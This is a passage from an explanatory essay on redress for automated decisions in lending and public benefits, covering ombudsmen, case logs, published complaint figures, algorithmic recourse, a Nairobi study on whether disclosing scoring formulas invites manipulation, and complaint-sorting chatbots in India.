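Brazil has a cheaper arrangement, a public platform called consumidor.gov.br where consumers negotiate directly with companies that have joined voluntarily. The government runs the platform and publishes information on the disputes and agreements, but does not intervene. This may work well for a simple mistake, but if the company refuses to change its decision, the consumer has to start again elsewhere.

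Pi and Proctor discuss a proposal by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, for a special AI ombudsman. They suggest either creating a new body or adding technical staff to existing ones. Adding staff seems better for loans and benefits, because claimants often don't know what kind of software refused them. The South African bank check only adds up deposits, so an ombudsman limited to AI might turn Thandi away.

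The most serious objection is cost. A $5 review would use up most of the $7.50 that Grace's loan would earn in the earlier example, and a case that reached India's ombudsman would cost more than the loan earns.

Lenders can reduce the cost by reviewing similar complaints together. Suppose 200 people dispute accounts opened through the same agent. An employee who earns $10 an hour spends six hours checking the agent's records, which costs 30 cents per complaint. Another minute on each file adds 17 cents. Small lenders can also share an ombudsman and pay according to how many customers they have. The ombudsman could investigate a sample of similar complaints and apply the result to all of them, except those where the customer's circumstances differ.

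### Correcting people who never complained

The next step, which organisations most often leave out, is to search for everyone else affected by the same fault. A complaint is evidence about the process as well as about one person's case. If the organisation corrects only that case, it knowingly leaves other people with wrong decisions.

PM-KISAN, an Indian payment to farmers, shows what can happen without this step. Between 2022 and 2025, people filed 152,102 complaints because the payments had stopped after a few instalments. According to Tech Observer, the government traced these complaints to digital land records that were incomplete or not connected to the payment system, and to local offices that did not respond. The same farmers complained repeatedly because closing a complaint did not reliably restore the payment. Fixing the land records would also help farmers who had never complained.

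Some faults can't be seen in a single case. Hiring software at the tutoring company iTutorGroup rejected more than 200 qualified applicants because of their age. Each rejection could have seemed like bad luck, but the pattern was clear once somebody looked at the rejections together.

After upholding a complaint, the reviewer should therefore ask what caused the error and who else it could have affected. In Grace's case, the lender that accepted the thief searches its records and finds 60 accounts opened from the same handset in two weeks. Only three of the people named on them have complained. The lender pauses all 60 debts and contacts everyone named on the accounts, using contact details that did not come from the false applications. Staff should check before deleting anything, because a smaller group, such as four accounts on one handset, might belong to a family sharing a phone.

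Thandi's case is harder because a bank record does not show what a deposit was for. The agency can still find people whose deposits exceeded the limit once, after six months below it. Suppose there are 10,000 of them, the agency asks each one about the deposit by text, and 6,000 reply. Reading the replies at five minutes each takes 500 hours, which costs about R140,000 at a salary of R500,000 a year. If 4,500 of the people who replied were entitled, the agency restores R1.67 million in grants. It should try to reach the 4,000 who did not reply in another way.

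A search like this can also find people who received money by mistake. The organisation can automatically make corrections that benefit people, but a person should review each case before it takes money back, so that one person's complaint doesn't automatically create debts for others.

Some faults call for withdrawing every decision at once. British exam boards withdrew the grades an algorithm had assigned and used teachers' assessments instead, so students did not each have to prove that their own grade was wrong. But the correction could not undo students' distress or restore opportunities they had already lost.

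### The case log

An organisation can search for similar cases only if it has recorded how it made each decision, not just the score. FinRegLab notes that lenders often combine scores with fixed rules and human judgment, so two applicants with the same score can get different results.

| What to record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Each input, its source and its date | Finding everyone affected by the same wrong record |
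| Version of the model and rules | Rerunning the decision and finding others made the same way |
| Score, threshold and any rule applied afterwards | Identifying what caused the refusal |
| Notice sent, and whether it arrived | Finding people who never had a chance to object |
| Reviewer, evidence opened and time spent | Detecting nominal review |
| Result and reasons | Comparing similar cases and checking overrides |
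| Corrections sent to others, and their replies | Confirming that the repair is complete |

The log should keep the values the software used when it made the decision. If the credit bureau deletes Grace's false debt and the lender keeps only a link to her current file, nobody will be able to see why the software refused her. The log should also link each complaint to the decision it disputes.

Review times need careful interpretation because some complaints take longer to settle than others. A reviewer might settle an obvious identity mix-up in one minute but need an hour for a disputed income. If a reviewer rejects 300 complaints in a day without opening the evidence, however, the organisation should examine those cases again.

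A detailed log also creates a privacy risk, because it contains financial records of people who never became customers. An organisation should limit access, keep the log separate from marketing data, and delete entries once the period for complaints and audits has passed. Deleting refused applications immediately would protect privacy better, but the lender could not then find and compensate the applicants if it later discovered a fault.

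An ombudsman also needs a legal right to see the log. The European Commission proposed a law that would have let courts order companies to disclose logs and other evidence about high-risk AI systems, but it withdrew the proposal in February 2025.

### Figures to publish

At a minimum, an organisation should publish the number of:

- automated decisions and refusals
- notices delivered
- complaints, by channel, with the time taken
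- decisions reversed
- people corrected without having complained
- errors found in a random sample of decisions that nobody challenged

The last two cover people whom complaint figures miss.

India is unusually open in publishing monthly figures for each ministry, together with the formula for a performance score. In February 2026 it simplified the calculation so that outsiders could check it more easily. But the formula is flawed because it lowers a ministry's score when people appeal a larger share of its closed complaints. This share makes up 15% of the score.

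A ministry that closes 1,000 complaints and receives 200 appeals scores 80 out of 100 on this measure. If it hides the appeal form and receives only 50 appeals, it scores 95, which adds 2.25 points to its total. Better decisions would also reduce appeals, so a higher score doesn't show which change caused it. Checking a random sample of closed complaints would be a fairer test.

Satisfaction figures have a similar problem. The government reports that 76% of people were satisfied in the first half of 2026. In July, the score used only online feedback because the government was changing its feedback call centre. That month, 569 of the 2,641 people who gave feedback about the banking division (22%) were satisfied. The two figures are hard to compare because the 76% covers all ministries, and people who leave feedback online may be angrier than those who answer a call. An organisation should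 therefore publish how it collected the feedback.

### Advice on how to get approved

Contesting a decision is the right response when the decision was wrong. If the lender's information and rules were correct but the person did not qualify, it may help instead to tell her what she could change so that the software would approve her, which is called algorithmic recourse.

Suppose Grace's lender approves applicants with at least 70 points and calculates the score as

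55 + 2 × (months with the same phone number) + 0.1 × (average balance in dollars) − 15 if there is an unpaid debt

Grace has had her number for five months and keeps an average balance of $100. With the false debt, she scores 55 + 10 + 10 − 15 = 60. Software that calculates ways to add ten points could suggest raising her average balance to $200 or keeping her number for another five months.

Both pieces of advice are accurate about the model but useless to Grace. If she could leave another $100 in her account, she wouldn't need to borrow $50. In five months the vegetable season will be over, and the lender may have changed its model. She could borrow $100 from a relative to raise her balance, but that would add another debt. If she contests the false debt instead, her score rises to 75 and she qualifies immediately.

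A lender should check the facts with the applicant before offering advice, or she may spend five months making up for a debt she never had. The advice should also suit her situation. The lender could ask what she can change and offer a smaller loan in the meantime. It should also promise to honour the advice for a stated period, as long as the rest of her finances don't get much worse.

Advice that a borrower can follow may not make her more likely to repay. If a model gives higher scores to people who make more calls, because they tend to repay, Grace could raise her score by calling her friends more often. Her income would stay the same, and the lender's advice would have made its score less accurate.

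### Whether disclosure helps people game the score

Lenders often object that applicants will manipulate their data if they know how a score works. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) tested this with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, who installed an app that recorded how they used their phones but not the content of their calls or texts. It imitated phone lenders' apps but paid cash rewards, because financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans.

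The researchers first recorded people's normal behaviour, then paid them to change one habit at a time. This showed which habits were easy to fake. Outgoing messages were easier to change than incoming ones, and texts easier than calls. Changing habits was at least 2.5 times as easy for the most able tenth of participants as for the least able tenth.

In the final stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified them as, for example, high earners. Some knew only the goal, while others also saw the exact formula and could use sliders to calculate what they would earn. The standard formula rewarded outgoing calls and penalised outgoing texts. On average, people who had not seen the formula made fewer calls and sent more texts, while those who had seen it shifted towards what it rewarded. These changes varied so much between people that they could have been due to chance.

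The researchers also built a formula that gave less weight to habits that were easy to fake. The table shows the typical error in the payments, which averaged about $3 a week, across all the goals they tested.

| Formula | Kept secret | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $4.00 | $4.93 |
| Designed to resist manipulation | $3.80 | $4.31 |

Disclosure increased the standard formula's error by 23% and the resistant formula's error by 13%. Replacing a secret standard formula with a disclosed resistant one increased the error by 8%. The later *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) reports this last increase as 9.3%, with a standard error of 4.2 percentage points.

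The objection is reasonable, but it applies mainly to publishing a whole formula. Grace's notice contains one fact about her own record. She can respond by paying the debt or proving that it is not hers, and the lender should welcome both. A lender can give reasons like this and still keep the exact weights and the signs of fraud it looks for confidential, as long as the ombudsman can inspect them.

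The experiment may not predict what would happen with real loans. Borrowers might try harder when they urgently need money, and organised fraudsters certainly would. The formulas also explained only about 2% of the differences in people's income.

Keeping the rules secret does not prevent gaming either. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, wanting to qualify for a larger loan was one of the five main reasons people gave for saving in digital accounts. Lenders may welcome this, because savings can help people repay. But when people have to guess the rules, those with technical skills or well-informed friends have an advantage.

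### When software handles the complaint

India's grievance system received more than 1.5 million complaints between January and mid-July 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Grievance disposal time cut to 13 days, over 15.2 lakh received* (2026). Software is an obvious way to sort so many. In May the government launched Samadhan Didi, a chatbot that takes spoken complaints in 22 languages. It asks for missing details, chooses the ministry and category, and files the complaint. This could greatly help people who cannot write in Hindi or English or do not know which office is responsible.

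The software that sorts complaints was trained on past ones, according to The New Indian Express' *AI powered ‘Samadhan Didi’ launched to simplify grievance filing across India*, so it may put a new kind of fault into an old category. A human official could choose "Others", but the government's performance score penalises ministries for complaints in that category. Both the software and the score could therefore make it harder to notice a new fault and find everyone affected by it.

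In June the minister Jitendra Singh announced a complaint system that combines AI with human judgment, because high closure rates had not always produced satisfied citizens (New Kerala, *Govt Develops AI-HI Hybrid Model to Boost Citizen Grievance Redressal*, 2026). The government also plans to use AI to detect complaints that officials have transferred or closed without solving the problem. This would be useful if it led staff to reopen those cases. But if complaints became harder to appeal once the software found they had been handled properly, people would need a way to challenge that finding too.

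People lose access to redress when software rejects, merges or closes their complaint and they are not told or cannot reach anyone able to reopen it. One way to prevent this is to let software translate, forward and group complaints, and accept clearly valid ones, but require a person to make every rejection. The organisation would sometimes accept an invalid complaint, but on a $50 loan that may cost less than investigating it. For larger sums, a person should also approve the payment.

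People should also be able to see and correct the category the software assigned, and staff should read a random sample of sorted complaints. The case log should have separate entries for the complaint software, including its version and any change it made to the person's words. If a translation error turns "this is not my debt" into "I cannot pay my debt", Grace will get a reply about repayment plans, and her reviewer won't know that she disputed the debt.

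Feedback can fail in the same way. The Indian state of Andhra Pradesh had registered 23,100 complaints through a chatbot by September 2026 and plans to collect feedback automatically after officials close cases, according to Prokerala's *AI-powered PGRS makes grievance redressal process citizen-friendly, says Andhra govt* (2026). If the chatbot has misunderstood someone, a one-to-five rating of the answer will not reveal the mistake. She needs an option to say that officials answered the wrong complaint, and someone to read what she writes.
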